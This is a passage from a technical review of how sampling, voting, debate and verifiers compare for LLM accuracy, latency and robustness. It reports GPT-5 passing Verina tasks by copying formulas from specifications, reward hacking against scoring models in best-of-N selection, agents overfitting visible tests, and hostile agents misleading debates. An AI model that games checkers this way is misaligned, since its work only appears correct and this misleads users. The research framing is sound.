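Other checkers return much more information. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve, a system in which models repeatedly rewrite promising earlier programs. The task was to write programs that find better solutions to nine open-ended mathematics problems, such as packing circles into a square. A checker gave each solution a numerical score, so an imperfect program could still be a useful starting point. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

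Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A very simple form of exchange did so on six. It showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the best ones. This exchange beat independent sampling on four problems, did worse on two and tied on three. The differences were often tiny, and ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. Changing the mathematical formulation of one problem improved the result more than any choice of search method did.

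Showing the model earlier programs had a larger effect in a study of mobile networks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity among competing services. One method generated independent programs and kept the best. The other repeatedly had the model revise one of the four best programs so far, given that program's code, score and a summary of how well it had served each user group. Both methods produced the same number of programs.

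On new data, independent sampling closed 16.3% of the gap between a baseline controller and a reference that could see the true state of the radio channel, while revision closed 32.1%. Revision closed 51.0% when it also had an existing program to start from, but independent sampling was not given one. Both methods had the same budget of programs, but revision used more tokens because its prompts are longer. Doubling the gain is still a substantial result. Revision also received a kind of feedback that a contest judge does not provide.

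### Shared subgoals in verified programming

Formal proofs are another case where partial work can be reused. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, had models write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. The proof checker Lean verifies each proof. Their multi-agent system works as follows:

1. An agent writes a program and states the facts that must hold while it runs.
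2. Software derives the separate claims that need proof, and an automatic solver handles the easy ones.
3. Different agents try to prove the remaining claims in parallel.
4. If an agent concludes that its claim cannot be proved as stated, it requests a change to the program.
5. After a change, the system tries to reuse the proofs it already has for the claims that remain.

To measure the value of this shared work, Gloeckle and colleagues ran the system on the Clever benchmark with increasing numbers of GPT-5 calls. They compared giving all the calls to one copy of the system with splitting them between two independent copies. One copy did better up to about 1,200 calls. For a single agent that reads Lean's error messages, a second independent attempt became the better use of calls after only 22. Extra calls therefore stay useful for much longer when agents can build on each other's proofs.

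This comparison is between one team and two smaller teams, so it does not show that a team beats separate agents. The overall success rates mostly point the other way:

| Model | Verina, separate agents | Verina, shared subgoals | Clever, separate agents | Clever, shared subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
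| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

Up to 16 separate agents had 32 turns each, for a maximum of 512 turns. The team could use up to 128 agents with eight turns each, for a maximum of 1,024. The separate agents did better than the team with three of the four models, despite their lower turn limit.

Each separate agent made a series of calls, reading Lean's error messages and correcting its own proof. Gloeckle and colleagues found that the best way to divide a fixed number of calls was into several attempts of about 6 to 16 turns each. On Codeforces, however, attempts of one call each made the best use of calls. Lean's messages identify the step that failed, which may explain why a few rounds of correction help here.

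The team may have an advantage on problems too large for one agent. With Claude 4.5 Opus, the team used more than 350 subagents to produce a verified version of Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is hard to prove correct. A person had first divided the algorithm into three parts and written a specification for each.

### A shared search for software bugs

A search for bugs has many right answers, so agents can also gain by looking for different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents received the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and were asked to review each other's findings. For comparison, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating.

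With Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

Much of this difference comes from where the agents were allowed to look. Anthropic had confined the separate agents to the core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws lay outside them. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in tokens per flaw within the core code. The totals agree with this only roughly. If all 27 million tokens count towards the flaws in the core code, the communicating agents used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. But 21 is a small count, and luck alone could easily have made it 15 or 30.

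Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The separate agents found nine others that the larger group missed, so the two searches together found more flaws than either did alone.

A cleaner test would give 45 separate agents the same token budget and the same freedom to search anywhere, but no forum. These agents might duplicate much of each other's work. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. A forum lets agents see what others are already doing, and the agents in the bug search built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. This benefit comes from dividing up the search, which doesn't require agents to improve each other's answers.

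Another agent, rather than a program, made the final decision on whether a flaw was new and real, so the counts depend on a model that may make mistakes.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, but a test suite can miss a bug. Let f be the probability that a wrong sample passes. If a program keeps drawing samples and returns the first one that passes, the result is right with probability

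p / (p + f(1 − p)).

This formula does not depend on the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. At p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the success rate cannot exceed 69% however many samples are drawn, even though coverage approaches 100%.

This can reverse the choice between cheap calls and an expensive agent. The table returns to the earlier example and assumes that wrong programs from both methods pass at the same rate:

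| Budget | Single calls, perfect checker | Agent, perfect checker | Single calls, f = 0.05 | Agent, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 79% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| $0.60 | 96% | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| $3.00 | 100% | 99.9% | 69% | 95% |

With a perfect checker, single calls do better than the agent at every budget. With a checker that accepts 5% of wrong programs, the agent does better at budgets of $0.60 or more, because a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. The success-per-dollar rule therefore depends on a reliable checker as well as on p and c.

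Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They used a benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second. Several of these models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

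The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that test. The models are old, and for some of them the best number was much higher when the penalty was low, but the argument about easy and hard tasks doesn't depend on the model.

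Even a perfect proof checker can accept an unwanted solution if the specification allows it. In an early test of the *WybeCoder* system, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the Verina tasks, often by copying a formula from the specification into the program. Gloeckle and colleagues then added a judge model that rejected such shortcuts, and the rate fell to 51.9%.

### How a scoring model fails as N grows

When a scoring model ranks samples instead of accepting or rejecting them, drawing more samples makes it more likely that the top-ranked reply is one whose score is too high. Suppose 1% of a model's replies have a flaw that causes the scoring model to give them the top score. The chance of selecting a flawed reply is then about 10% with ten samples, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300.

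Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that as N grows, the expected true quality of the selected reply either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once. In the harmful case, quality rises to a peak and then falls while the score keeps rising. They call the peak the hacking threshold and give a method for finding it, which needs some examples with known true quality. Best-of-N with a scoring model therefore needs a limit on N even when compute is not a constraint.

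### Choosing a program without the official tests

Most users who ask for a program have no complete test suite, so one substitute for the contest judge is to have the model write tests as well. *ZeroCoder* (2026) describes two common ways to use these tests. MaxPass returns the program that passes the most tests. CodeT groups programs that pass and fail the same tests, then picks a group according to how strongly its programs and tests support each other. This is partly a vote, based on what the programs do rather than how they are written. It can also exceed the accuracy ceiling of returning the first accepted sample. If 69% of accepted programs are right, comparing many of them will usually favour the right behaviour.

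Results depend heavily on the rule used to select a program. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), three models each wrote ten programs and ten test suites per task. The selection rules MaxPass and CodeT both clearly beat choosing a program at random, and MaxPass was more robust than CodeT.

A stronger option is a model trained to look for bugs. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that reads a problem and one program, runs its own tests and gives a verdict. If it rejects the program, it also describes the suspected bug and, except for programs that don't compile, tries to supply an input that triggers it. Most of its training reward for rejecting a program came from finding an input that made the program fail, so it could not do well by guessing.

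The table shows how often different methods selected a correct program from pools of 8 or 64, on two sets of contest problems:

| Selection method | Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench, 8 | Same, 64 | Qwen3-235B, OJBench, 8 | Same, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 66.2% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Scoring model | 67.1% | 68.0% | 37.6% | 34.9% |
| Model-written tests (CodeT) | 72.7% | 70.5% | 41.0% | 40.6% |
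| Earlier trained verifier | 73.6% | 73.7% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| ARBITER, one check per program | 76.8% | 82.6% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| ARBITER, eight checks per program | 79.5% | 84.6% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 81.1% | 86.3% | 55.6% | 62.1% |

Going from 8 to 64 programs raised coverage in both columns, but CodeT's accuracy fell slightly. On OJBench with 64 programs, the scoring model did worse than a random choice, the pattern Khalaf and colleagues describe. Of the methods in the table, only the trained verifiers gained from the larger pools on both sets of problems, and the earlier verifier's gain on LiveCodeBench was negligible.

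Deng and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from published work and generated new pools for ARBITER with the same models, so small differences mean little. They also did not give the methods equal computation. Checking each of 64 programs eight times takes 512 verifier runs, each with its own tests and reasoning. A fair calculation of success per dollar has to include the cost of these runs in c.

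Selection is harder for changes to real software. In *FunDM* (2026), a coding agent attempted each of 100 GitHub issues about eight times. A judge model read the records of these attempts and chose the one it judged most likely to pass hidden tests. Its choices solved 74 issues, compared with 54.9 for random choice. Perfect selection would have solved all 100, because every issue included had both passing and failing attempts. The judge achieved less than half of the possible gain over random choice.

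A small set of real tests can help, but small sets are easy to overfit. In *How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?* (2026), using four visible tests to choose among eight programs came within about four points of a perfect choice on two benchmarks. The loss was much larger in *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents improved other AI agents over several rounds and kept the version that scored best on 10 to 50 visible cases. Over 25 runs, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on those cases and 1.8 on new ones. Some had specialised in the visible cases, and others had won by a single case. Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem when programs searched for good combinations of model calls on competition mathematics. Noisy scores led the search to pick designs that did worse on new problems than a plain majority vote.

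A verifier that explains its verdict can also help a model revise a failed attempt. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B revise programs for the hardest problems in their set, up to eight times each. The average score started at 12.8 out of 100. The best revision reached 28.5 when the model was given only its previous program, 35.5 when it was also given the official verdict and score, and 39.1 with ARBITER's verdict and description of the bug. On the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, with at most 50 official submissions per problem, the expected score was 385 with ARBITER's feedback, above the gold-medal threshold of 361. It was 335 with the official judge's feedback, partly because each request for that feedback used up a submission. Neither test included fresh programs selected by ARBITER, so these results don't show whether revision was a better use of the verifier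 than resampling.

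## Experiments with faulty or persuasive participants

In most of the experiments described so far, every group member was meant to answer correctly. But a member can be faulty, for instance because it runs a weaker model, or hostile, because someone has instructed it to promote a wrong answer. A method is robust if such members rarely change the final answer. Robustness matters most when the members are different models or come from different suppliers. If all samples come from one model and one prompt, a bad sample is usually just due to chance.

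A faulty participant controls only its own vote when models vote independently, but in an exchange its messages can also change how the others vote.

### Two bad members out of seven

Suppose seven members answer a yes-or-no question. Two always give the wrong answer, and the other five are each right with probability 0.8. The vote is right only if at least four of the five honest members are right, which happens 73.7% of the time. With seven honest members it would be right 96.7% of the time, so the two bad members lower the vote's accuracy by 23 percentage points. They lower it less when there are many possible wrong answers. If the honest members' mistakes all differ, three right answers are enough to win, and the vote is right at least 94% of the time.

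Suppose the honest members now read all the answers to the yes-or-no question and revise once, while the bad members repeat theirs. If this round corrects 40% of the honest members' wrong answers and spoils 20% of their right ones, their accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the final vote is right only 57.0% of the time. If it still corrects 40% but spoils only 5%, their accuracy rises to 0.84 and the vote is right 81.7% of the time, so the exchange helps despite the two bad members.

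Under the threshold rule, honest members that start with an accuracy of 0.8 gain from the exchange only if they correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they abandon right ones. This calculation assumes that they revise their answers independently, which is unlikely if they have all read the same persuasive message.

### Debates with a hostile member

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran five-round debates among three agents on 262 hard mathematics problems. In a group of three Llama-3.1-70B agents, the honest members were right 42% of the time by the last round. Their accuracy fell to 22% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the agents and was prompted to defend a wrong answer confidently. It rose to 71% when gpt-oss-120b joined as an honest member instead.

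Another of their measures shows how a debate can do worse than a vote. It covers the questions on which every honest member started with the right answer. With one hostile member among three, a vote at that point is always right, by two to one. But when the hostile member was another Llama, at least one honest member had given up the right answer by the end of the debate on 30.8% of these questions. This happened on 13.6% even in groups with no hostile member. For GPT-4.1, a hostile member raised the rate only from 8.7% to 9.1% on the same problems, but from 0.4% to 7.3% on a set of science problems.

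Exchange can also protect a group. When Nilayam and colleagues kept the hostile Llama but replaced one of the two honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. The same change helped GPT-4.1 on both sets of problems. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because the new model is one of the two honest members counted and may be harder to mislead. The experiment measured how agents revise and did not compare the debates with a vote among the same three models.

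A mixture-of-agents is similarly vulnerable, because the model call that merges the answers takes every answer as input. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues in which a single deceptive agent cancelled the method's gains.

Hostile members can also win by outvoting the others. In *MADBench* (2026), three of five members gave the same wrong answer, and the attack succeeded in 28.3% of cases. At most 3.26% of the honest members that had started with a right answer switched to a wrong one, so most of the attack's success seems to have come from the attackers' own votes. Three matching votes out of five would also win a vote without discussion. The paper leaves open whether better-argued messages would persuade more honest members.

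### Conformity without anyone hostile

Honest agents can also mislead each other. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 60.7% on a set of hard academic questions when they debated, and 66.7% when they revised their own answers in isolation.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used a similar control to separate the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of extra attempts. Three copies of a model either debated for three rounds or reconsidered their own answers for three rounds without seeing the others'. In tests of three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

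Debate was also slightly more accurate than a vote on the opening answers, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama, but it used twelve calls while the vote used three. The isolated agents also made twelve calls, and debate was clearly more accurate than they were only for Llama, whose accuracy fell when it reconsidered alone.

To find out when an agent changes its mind, the researchers forced it to answer after reading the other agents' messages but before writing any reasoning. When Qwen changed its answer in a debate, this forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% in the isolated runs. Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers' messages therefore seems to justify a choice they have already made. But agents don't only copy conclusions, since the arguments in the messages accounted for 69%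 of the messages' influence on Qwen, and the stated answers for the rest.

After twelve rounds of debate, 94–99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups of isolated agents. By the formula for effective votes, three debaters then counted as 1.02–1.07 independent voters, and three isolated agents as 1.70–2.10.

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment on how people choose music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The study covered 13 models and 168,480 agents.

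Without these counts, two random halves of a population recommended almost the same songs. When agents could see the counts, parallel populations of the same model favoured different songs, depending on who had chosen first. For all 13 models, when songs were also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent agents' preferences did. In the original human experiment, popularity moved back towards independent taste over time in 15 of 16 populations, but this did not happen consistently with the models.

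More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, although the human participants listened to real songs under different conditions. The experiment has no right answer, so it can't measure how much herding reduces accuracy. It does suggest that a few bad early answers could have a lasting effect when later agents see a running tally.

### Unanimity before and after an exchange

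In the logs of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five-agent debates on MMLU-Pro, the group ended unanimous and wrong on 41 of the 250 questions (16.4%), compared with six (2.4%) for five independent samples. A vote on the debaters' opening answers would have scored only 0.8 points lower than the debate and used 78.4% fewer tokens. Debate therefore barely changed the number of wrong answers but made far more of them unanimous, so agreement among agents can be misleading.

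Suppose a question has two possible answers and each member of a group of five is right with probability 0.6. If they answer independently, all five are right 7.8% of the time and all five are wrong 1.0% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 88% of the time. If four members copy the fifth, the group is always unanimous but right only 60% of the time. A user who sees five matching answers can't tell these cases apart without knowing whether the members read each other's work.

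In Batra and colleagues' experiment, groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. The third agent's agreement therefore often added little evidence that the answer was correct. Anyone running a debate can keep the agents' opening answers and use the agreement among them as the measure of confidence, which requires no extra model calls.

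### Mistakes that isolated members share

Isolation prevents a mistake from spreading, but it can't help if members make the same mistake on their own. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three separate calls produced trading signals with a correlation of 0.96, equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single call, whereas a majority of three independent calls with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

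Using different models makes errors less correlated, but not independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges and found an average error correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. Two judges trained from the same kind of model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

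*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one large set of results, every pair did so more often than chance would predict, and on another, 97.5% of pairs did. The agreement was stronger between more accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Adding more models of the same kind would probably not have closed this gap.

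*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random variation from shared bias, using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in its separate samples were practically uncorrelated, so more sampling can average them out. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than across families. When most models overestimate the same quantity, averaging their estimates gives a stable overestimate.

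A misleading document in the shared prompt has a similar effect. If a note attached to the treasure chest problem gives the wrong number of diamonds, every sample may use it, and a hundred samples would then agree on the wrong total. A debate among agents that have all read the note is no safer, unless one of them can recognise the mistake. Isolation becomes useful again when members receive different documents, because a false document can then affect only the members that received it.

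### Can an exchange expose a bad member?

Defenders of exchange can reply that a vote protects a group only when bad members are in the minority. It also gives a well-supported minority answer no extra weight. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a majority vote was right 74.3% of the time, while at least one member had the right answer 84.3% of the time. A group that examines its members' arguments or remembers their past performance might recover some of the right answers that the vote missed.

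Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested credibility scoring on teams in which three of five members were hostile. All members start with the same credibility score. After each question, a judge model rates the team's answer and estimates how much each member contributed to it. Members gain credibility for contributing to a good answer and lose it for contributing to a bad one. A coordinator model uses these credibility scores when it writes the team's next answer.

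This method did best on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, ahead of a majority vote, but the vote did best on GSM8K. The members in these experiments communicated before voting, so the vote was not single-turn aggregation. That may explain how it worked with a hostile majority, since the honest members had persuaded some hostile ones to give the right answer. On 50 programming tasks, communication lowered a single agent's accuracy from 32% to 16%, and the credibility scores did not restore it.

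The credibility scores depend on the quality of the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with a model of 3 billion parameters, the accuracy of their best team on GSM8K fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if a much stronger judge is available, it might be better to give it the task directly. Credibility weights also helped when agents never communicated, raising the share of fully correct answers by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 5.75 points on harder mathematics, compared with equal weights.

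Who assigns the weights also matters. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two methods in groups of four strong members, two weak ones and one hostile one. One method weights answers by members' self-reported confidence, and the hostile member always reported complete confidence. The strong members' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%. In the method the researchers propose, each member scores the answers it receives, discards some of the lowest-scoring ones and uses the rest to revise its own answer. With this method, the strong members' accuracy stayed between 77% and 80%.

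They also tested groups of four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents and three hostile ones on competition mathematics. The honest agents all started with the right answer to every problem. After six rounds, a majority of them was right on 10% of problems with self-reported confidence and on 93.3% with the members' own scoring. A plain vote on the opening answers would have been right every time, by at least four votes to three, and would have taken seven calls, compared with 91 for the protected exchange.

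Batra and colleagues found that a description of another agent's track record influenced all three of their models more than a description of its professional status did. Relying on a track record is sensible if the record is real, but a hostile agent could invent one.

It is safer to base weights on performance on questions with known answers. *DarkForest* estimates each member's reliability as the number of correct answers plus one, divided by the number of valid answers plus two. A member with 70 correct answers out of 98 valid ones gets a reliability of 0.71. The system also reduces the weight of members whose agreement adds little new evidence, and it collects all opening answers before a coordinator sees any of them. A member that performs well on the test questions and turns hostile later would keep its weight.

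Weighting votes can help even when all samples come from one model. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, divided 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B into 16 groups. Groups whose samples disagreed passed part of their vote to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. Perfect selection among the 16 groups' answers would have reached 44.7%, so the method recovered more than a third of the possible gain without any sample reading another.

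A reliable checker protects better than any of these weights because persuasive messages don't affect its result, but independent sampling can use a checker too. Exchange has its own advantage when a minority member finds something the others can verify, such as a counterexample or a passage in a source they haven't read.

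## Timing measurements and use in products

Independent samples can all run at the same time because none of them has to wait for another. A vote therefore takes as long as its slowest sample, plus a moment for counting, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts at less than a tenth of a second. In a debate, each round has to finish before the next one starts. If agent i takes t(i, r) seconds in round r, the latencies are

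vote = maxᵢ t(i, 1)

debate = maxᵢ t(i, 1) + maxᵢ t(i, 2) + … + maxᵢ t(i, R)

for R rounds, counting the opening answers as a round. According to *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), the running time of a debate grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Times in *Beyond Single Models* (2025) roughly fit this. Debates led by Mistral-7B reached consensus after 1.5 rounds on average and took 22.5 seconds, while those led by Gemma2-9B needed 2.1 rounds and 28.1 seconds.

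### Five samples and three rounds

Suppose five samples run in parallel and take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 60 seconds. The full vote ends after 60 seconds. If the three fastest samples agree, the other two can't change the result, so the vote can stop after 30 seconds. A three-round debate takes about 180 seconds if each round takes 60.

Wunderlich and colleagues assume that models read about twelve times as fast as they write. On that assumption, reading all five answers adds about 14 seconds to each later round, and the debate takes about 207 seconds. But agents may write less once they can build on their peers' work. On graduate-level science questions, Ferreira and colleagues' debates typically generated 0.6 times as much text as the nine-sample votes.

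Published latencies don't always show the advantage of running samples in parallel because, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, latency can mean either the summed time of all calls or the elapsed time. The five-sample vote takes 170 seconds by the first definition and 60 by the second, which is how long a user waits for the answer.

### Stopping before the slowest sample

A vote that waits for more samples is more likely to be delayed by a slow one. Suppose a call takes 25 seconds nine times out of ten and 60 seconds otherwise, for an average of 28.5. At least one of five calls is slow 41% of the time, so a five-sample vote takes 39 seconds on average, or 38% longer than one call. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports an increase of about 47% for five samples. With the call times above, a three-round debate has to wait for the slowest call in every round and averages 118 seconds.

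Early stopping can remove most of the delay. If all samples agree, a vote that stops after three of them waits for a slow call less than 1% of the time and averages 25.3 seconds, which is faster than a single call.

A vote can stop early without changing the result once the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of answers still missing. *EMS* (2026) applies such a rule and also delays some of the calls. With five voters, it starts only three, the smallest number that could settle the vote, and starts the other two if those three disagree. If the first three samples take 20, 25 and 30 seconds and agree, this saves two samples. If they disagree, the other two start after 30 seconds, so a vote that would have taken 60 seconds may take 90.

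*MARS* (2026) can stop before any sample has finished. At regular checkpoints, the software gives each unfinished chain of reasoning a short instruction to stop thinking and records the answer. It then removes the instruction and lets the chain continue. Once the vote is unlikely to change, it ends all the chains. The result matches the full vote with high probability.

These rules help least on questions where the samples disagree. If the first four answers split two to two, the vote can't be decided until the fifth arrives, which takes 60 seconds in the example. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that searches a tree of partial solutions. Early stopping can shorten many requests, but those that never meet the stopping condition still cause the longest delays.

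### How long debates wait

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, measured how much time agents lose by waiting for each other. Their agents were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1:

| Questions | Fastest agent, per round | Middle agent | Slowest agent | Rounds until agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s | 2.0 |
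| MMLU | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s | 2.3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s | 4.1 |

By these figures, an AIME debate that waits for every agent takes about 25 minutes. A vote on the opening answers would take about six minutes, or half a minute if the two fastest agents agreed. Leaving out one slow model in advance would not eliminate the delay, because the slowest agent varied between rounds. On GSM8K, the slowest was DeepSeek-R1 in half of the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

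Ruan and colleagues' system, Aegean, makes debates faster in two ways. It starts the next round once a majority of the agents have answered, and it ends the debate when two of the three agents have supported the same answer for two rounds in a row. It then cancels any calls still running. They compared it with a debate that waits for all agents in every round and has a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

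With three models accessed through commercial services, Aegean cut the average time from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on GSM8K, from 57.2 to 13.8 on MMLU, from 72.5 to 26.4 on AIME, and from 543.6 to 198.8 on olympiad problems. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the accuracy of ordinary debate.

The paper reports speed-ups of 1.2 to 20 times for Aegean. The upper end comes from AIME questions arriving at a rate of one per second on the researchers' own hardware. Aegean took 325 seconds per question, while a debate with a limit of six rounds took 6,571. With a limit of four rounds, the debate took 937 seconds, which reduces the speed-up to 2.9 times. Much of the 6,571 seconds was probably spent in a queue, because new questions arrived faster than the system could finish the old ones.

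Aegean is still a debate, and Ruan and colleagues did not time a single-turn vote. Their results show how much time debates lose by waiting for slow agents and running unnecessary rounds. A vote has only one round and can also use early stopping.

Stopping too soon can lower accuracy, however. When Aegean accepted the first agreement between two of three agents on GSM8K, accuracy was 85%, compared with about 98% when the agreement had to last for two rounds. If the first setting is close to an early-stopped vote, as it seems to be, the extra round was well worth the few seconds it took. On olympiad problems with five models, the first answer to arrive took 17 seconds but was almost never right. Waiting for three matching answers took 1,346 seconds and raised accuracy to about 43%. Requiring all five to match took 1,695 seconds and did not raise accuracy further.

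Ruan and colleagues also prove that Aegean's answers never get worse from one round to the next. The proof assumes that an agent's answer is always at least as good as the best one it has read. In some debates, agents abandon right answers, which contradicts this assumption, so the timing results are more convincing than the guarantee.

### Voting and debate on the same machine

Ferreira and colleagues timed voting and debate on one workstation with two consumer graphics cards. Each job consisted of 100 problems or 40 biographies. Across 23 models and five tasks, a job took an average of 5 minutes with single answers, 12 minutes with nine-sample votes and 20 minutes with three-round debates among three agents. Debate took 1.3 times as long as voting on GSM8K and 1.8 times as long on CommonsenseQA.

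These times are for whole batches, so they don't show how long one user would wait. While one debate waits for its slowest agent, the cards can work on other questions, so the batch time depends mainly on the amount of work. If a single user had enough hardware to run all nine samples at once, three similar rounds of debate would take about three times as long as the vote.

Comparing methods only at an equal number of calls does not account for differences in latency. In Huang and Caragea's shopping experiment, the ten samples can all run at once, whereas the ten-call debate needs five sequential steps. They note the debate's higher latency and advise users to weigh it against the gain in accuracy.

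None of these timings includes a single long chain of reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 30,000 tokens takes five minutes, while five chains of 6,000 tokens run in parallel take one minute. Whether the five shorter chains are also more accurate depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the choice between one long chain of thought and several parallel samples with the same total token budget. Longer thinking lowers a single chain's error rate only to a floor, and more samples lower the error rate only to a floor set by the failures that all samples share. With enough samples, parallel sampling is more accurate if its floor is lower. For example, if all samples fail together on 6% of questions and the single chain's floor is 10%, parallel sampling can be both faster and more accurate. If the chain's floor is instead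 4%, the user has to choose between speed and accuracy.

### Limited capacity and slow checkers

The time advantage depends on having enough hardware or a high enough request limit from a vendor. If only two of the five samples can run at once and they start in the order listed, the vote ends after 110 seconds instead of 60. If only one can run at a time, the vote takes 170 seconds, and a fifteen-sample vote takes about as long as a fifteen-call debate, apart from the debate's extra reading. With ample capacity, adding participants adds little time. When Ruan and colleagues increased Aegean from three to seven copies of Qwen3-8B, the time per problem rose by 23% to 33%.

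When a vote finishes early, most of the computation has already been done. Stopping the example after 30 seconds halves the wait, but the five samples have already run for 135 of their combined 170 seconds, so cancelling the last two saves only about a fifth of the computation.

Starting samples in stages saves more. Gloeckle and colleagues compared three schedules for up to eight attempts to prove a claim: all at once, one after another, or in groups of one, one, two and four, with no new group started after an attempt succeeded. Many claims needed only one attempt, so the staged schedule came close to the one-at-a-time schedule in total computation and to the all-at-once schedule in latency.

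The table illustrates the trade-off for attempts that take 60 seconds each and succeed with probability p, assuming that a checker recognises success immediately:

| Schedule | Average wait, p = 0.5 | Attempts used | Average wait, p = 0.125 | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | 60 s | 8 | 60 s | 8 |
| Groups of 1, 1, 2 and 4 | 109 s | 2.3 | 194 s | 5.8 |
| One at a time | 120 s | 2.0 | 315 s | 5.3 |

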